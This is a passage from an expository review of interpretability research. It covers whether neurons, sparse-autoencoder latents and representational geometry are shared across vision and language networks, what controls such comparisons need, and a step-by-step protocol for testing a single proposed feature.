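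*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes an automatic search for matching neurons across networks that have less in common: classifiers, networks trained without labels, a version of CLIP, and image generators. To compare a generator with another network, the researchers generated images, fed them to the other network, and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. To find neurons common to several networks, they kept the generator's neurons that had a match in every other network.

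Typically, about 50 shared concepts remained. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, they included heads, hands, shirts and fish, as well as contours and shading. The search uses no labels, so it can find features that nobody has named. In one picture of a dog, two matching neurons from different networks fired where the tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible, so "tongue" is not quite the right name for what they detect.

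Even unrelated networks will also produce at least one match, because the most highly correlated pair of neurons is always a mutual match. A count of matches therefore needs a baseline. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) provides one. The researchers matched image generators with versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images. This time each neuron had to be the other's single best match. Untrained networks produced few matches. When the researchers shuffled one trained network's activations, so that they were comparing responses to different patches, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

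In trained networks, the number of shared neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so shared neurons make up a much smaller fraction.

The cleanest test of the seed comes from language models only. Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models of the same size, trained in the same way from different seeds:

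| Neurons in each model | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share of neurons matched after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 17% |
| 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5% |

Training clearly produces shared neurons, but 95% of the neurons in the largest model had no match in its twin. The test is strict because when one model spreads a feature over two neurons, at most one of them can match. Still, this evidence makes it hard to argue that most neurons are units any network would find.

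Superposition may explain why the rest do not match. Dravid and colleagues propose a model in which features compete for clean neurons. Rank the features by importance, and let the importance of feature r be proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let sᵣ measure how far feature r dominates the neuron that represents it best. The model assumes that a network with N neurons maximises

Σ importance(r) × log(1 + sᵣ), with Σ sᵣ at most proportional to N

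Because of the logarithm, purifying an already clean neuron helps less and less. The best solution is sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. If β is 2 and r₀ is 1,000, feature 100 has a score of 99, feature 500 has a score of 3, and feature 2,000 has a score of zero and stays mixed with others. Quadrupling the number of neurons only doubles r₀, so the number of clean features grows more slowly than the network.

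On this account, two networks may contain the same features but mix the less important ones differently. The growth rate alone is weak support for the model, because choosing a suitable β can give any power below 1. The model also predicts that shared neurons become purer in larger networks while the others become more mixed. Dravid and colleagues tested this by using GPT-5.4 to judge whether the 20 images that most excited a neuron had one feature in common. Both predictions held in CLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators. DINOv3 is an exception to the growth pattern, with no steady increase in shared neurons. Its training keeps some internal statistics close to their earlier values, which may change how it arranges features among neurons.

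### Matching latents and blocks

If features are directions, researchers should compare dictionaries instead of neurons. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on the last layers of three networks at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images and text) and a vision transformer trained on labels. At each training step, the activations of one network i determine the active latents zᵢ, which must then rebuild the activations of all three:

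L = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − Dⱼzᵢ‖

Here xⱼ is network j's activations for the same images, and Dⱼ is that network's own dictionary. A latent for dog faces must therefore be computable from any one network's activations and help reconstruct the activations of the other two.

More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents fired about equally often in all three networks. A latent could still mean different things in different networks, firing on dogs in one and on just as many boats in another, so Thasarathan and colleagues also checked how often a latent fired on the same image patch in all three. When one of the roughly 100 latents that contributed most to the reconstruction fired in a given network, it also fired on the same patch in the other two 50% to 80% of the time. Across all latents, the rate was lower, from 27% for DINOv2 to 34% for SigLIP.

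Training with a loss that rewards sharing is bound to produce some shared directions. As a more independent check, Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with ordinary ones trained separately on each network. They paired the directions as closely as possible and counted a pair as a match if the two were less than 60 degrees apart. By this generous standard, 38% of the directions matched for the transformer trained on labels, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. Random directions produced no matches, so the overlap is not due to chance. But most directions in the shared dictionary had no counterpart in a dictionary trained on the same layer of the same network.

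A few latents fired almost entirely for DINOv2, some in response to lines converging on a vanishing point and others to the tilt of a scene. DINOv2 learned partly by matching different views of one picture, which would reward attention to geometry. Perspective is a real regularity in photographs whether or not other networks represent it, so a feature found in only one network is not necessarily arbitrary.

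Jerpelea and Ananthram compared blocks of directions instead of single latents. They trained featurizers separately on CLIP and DINOv3 and matched the blocks by how closely their activations correlated. A few hundred blocks out of thousands matched strongly, and they report that blocks truly private to one network were rare. They give no threshold for "private" and no count for random or untrained networks, so the result is preliminary.

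Their other experiment makes the two networks look less alike. They trained a joint featurizer with 4,096 blocks shared by both networks and 2,048 reserved for each, then checked which blocks from the separately trained featurizers reappeared in it. They recovered 82% of DINOv3's blocks, but only 26% of those were among the shared blocks. For CLIP they recovered 53%, and 62% of those were shared. So about 21% of DINOv3's blocks and 33% of CLIP's had a counterpart that served both networks. The researchers fixed the number of shared and reserved blocks in advance, which may have influenced these figures.

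### Similar geometry, different units

Two layers can also be alike as wholes. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis: as networks grow, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. One of their measures compares neighbours. For each item, take its k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate the fraction that appear in both lists:

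score = average of |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

If an image's ten nearest neighbours in one network include three of the captions' ten nearest neighbours in the other, its score is 0.3.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this by shuffling the pairs to match each image with the wrong caption. Some measures of overall geometry still gave substantial scores, which rose with the width of the layers. Searching more pairs of layers for the best match inflated the scores further. After they corrected for both effects, the apparent convergence of overall geometry largely disappeared. Agreement about which items were neighbours remained, and still increased with the ability of the language model.

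In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 images is about 1% of the collection, so two networks can agree because nothing closer is available. The score between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of networks of the same kind, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's vision network, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collection grew. They also cite work from 2025 in which agreement depended on how much information the two kinds of data share.

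*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also finds far less agreement between vision and language than within either. But *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats each caption as an incomplete description of its scene, so low agreement may partly reflect the caption rather than the network. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes some of the dispute to studies using measures of different strength under different settings.

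For vision networks, then, similar geometry is well supported. It does not follow that they have the same units. Let X be a table with one row of activations per image. Rotating the layer changes it to XQ, but the table of similarities between images stays the same:

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Rotating AlexNet's layer at random removed most of its concept detectors, but it would leave every image with the same neighbours. Measures based on the similarities between images give the same result before and after such a rotation.

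Sparse autoencoders are less sensitive to rotations of the activations than neurons are. Their loss depends on distances, so rotating the activations rotates the best dictionary, and each latent fires on the same images as before. Two networks with exactly the same geometry would therefore have equivalent best dictionaries even if none of their neurons matched. But the geometries of real networks are only similar, and several dictionaries may be about equally good.

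### Different runs, different dictionaries

The circle of curve orientations shows how this can happen. If every angle is equally common, an autoencoder with latents at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° has the same average loss as one with latents at 20°, 110°, 200° and 290°. The seed determines which one training reaches. Someone comparing the two runs latent by latent would find no exact match, even though the network and its circle had not changed. A block containing both dimensions of the circle would avoid this, because it covers the same plane in both runs. In their synthetic data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most blocks in one run had a single clear counterpart in another, except where features tended to split.

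Ordinary autoencoders are less stable. In 2025 Fel and other colleagues reported that identical autoencoders trained on vision networks can learn very different dictionaries, and proposed archetypal sparse autoencoders as a remedy. In these, each dictionary entry must be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If the only activations were (2, 0) and (0, 2), an entry could be (1, 1) but not (2, −1). A relaxed version lets entries move slightly outside these limits to fit the activations better.

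The constraint makes dictionaries more alike because it leaves training fewer options, and it keeps the entries near activations that occur. However, a researcher can always get stability by restricting the tool. A dictionary made of the neurons' own axes would be the same in every run, but many of its entries would still be polysemantic. Stability is therefore evidence for a dictionary only if its entries also pass tests of what they detect and what they do.

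Changing the size of the dictionary causes a different problem. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether autoencoders find a canonical set of latents, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They worked with language models only, and used two methods:

- In stitching, they moved latents from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace latents that the small one already had. Others improved its performance when added, so the small dictionary had been incomplete.
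- They also trained a further autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. Many latents turned out to be combinations of simpler ones, rather as a "red cube" latent might combine "red" and "cube".

A small dictionary therefore misses features, while a large one contains compounds. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task, or looking for canonical units with another method. Their results are evidence against this tool, but they don't settle whether a network has canonical units. The same tests could be run on vision networks, where there are already signs of the same problem. The six types of autoencoder that Grandien and colleagues trained on CLIP produced very different hierarchies from the same activations.

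### What random networks and random directions score

Two dictionaries can also agree because both reflect the images, regardless of what the network has learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automatic procedure rated the latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. This can happen because every occurrence of the word "dog" enters a language model as the same list of numbers, so a latent can respond to "dog" even if the model has learned nothing about dogs.

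That result is for language models, but the same reasoning applies to images. Two photographs of blue sky have similar pixels, and even a random network will usually give them similar activations. The available vision controls replace either the network or the dictionary with a random one:

| What the researchers measured | Control | Result with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the images that excite a direction (Klindt and colleagues) | Untrained network | Cluster directions still beat neurons |
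| Average Monosemanticity Score (Klotz and colleagues) | Untrained autoencoder | Hardly changes |
| Response to edited pictures (Klotz and colleagues) | Untrained autoencoder | Falls almost to zero |
| Matching neurons in different networks (Dravid and colleagues) | Untrained networks | Few matches |

A set of similar-looking images is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a feature. The response to edited pictures and the number of matching neurons are better evidence, because random substitutes do badly on both. A high score in the control means that the score cannot distinguish the trained unit from an untrained one, but the trained unit may still be meaningful.

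A fair control must also repeat any search that the researcher made. Suppose an unrelated latent has a 1% chance of matching the label "wheel" well enough to pass. If someone searches 500 such latents, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, assuming they are independent. Gröger and colleagues handle this by shuffling the data, repeating the whole search, and recording the best score each time. With K shuffles, the probability value is

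p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

If none of 200 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

### A protocol for one proposed unit

Most of the tests that Olah and colleagues applied to curve neurons would work for other features. Together with the later controls, they suggest a procedure for testing a single unit, such as a latent that someone has labelled "wheel". The tester should write down the label and the predictions before the tests begin, and should use new images.

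| Step | Control |
|---|---|
| Sort images from the unit's whole range of activation, weak as well as strong, into "wheel" and "no wheel" | Mix in images for random directions and for latents from an untrained copy of the network, without telling the people who sort them |
| Add, remove or gradually turn a wheel in a picture, and record the unit's response | Make equally large edits that leave the wheel alone, and edit similar things, such as plates and clocks |
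| Trace the earlier features and weights that activate the unit, and remove the ones that should matter | Remove other inputs of similar strength |
| Weaken or strengthen the unit, and check whether the scores for cars and bicycles change as predicted | Change random directions by the same amount, keep activations within their normal range, and record the effect on every class |
| Measure how much removing the unit harms accuracy on new images | Include wheels away from roads, and roads without wheels |
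| Retrain the tool with other seeds, dictionary sizes and block sizes, and look for the unit again | Search random dictionaries of the same size, and repeat the search with shuffled images |
| Look for the unit in networks with other seeds, then in ones with different data, designs and training tasks | Search untrained networks, and check that a rival such as "round object" does not explain the match better |

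Which tests a unit fails matters more than how many it passes. If the unit changes with the tool's seed but the same group of directions always affects the scores for cars, the network probably has a feature that the tool divides in different ways. If the latent recurs in every run but changing it affects no output, it may describe the photographs without being something the network uses. If it passes every step in one network but appears in no other, it may still be a real unit of that network, as DINOv2's latents for perspective may be.
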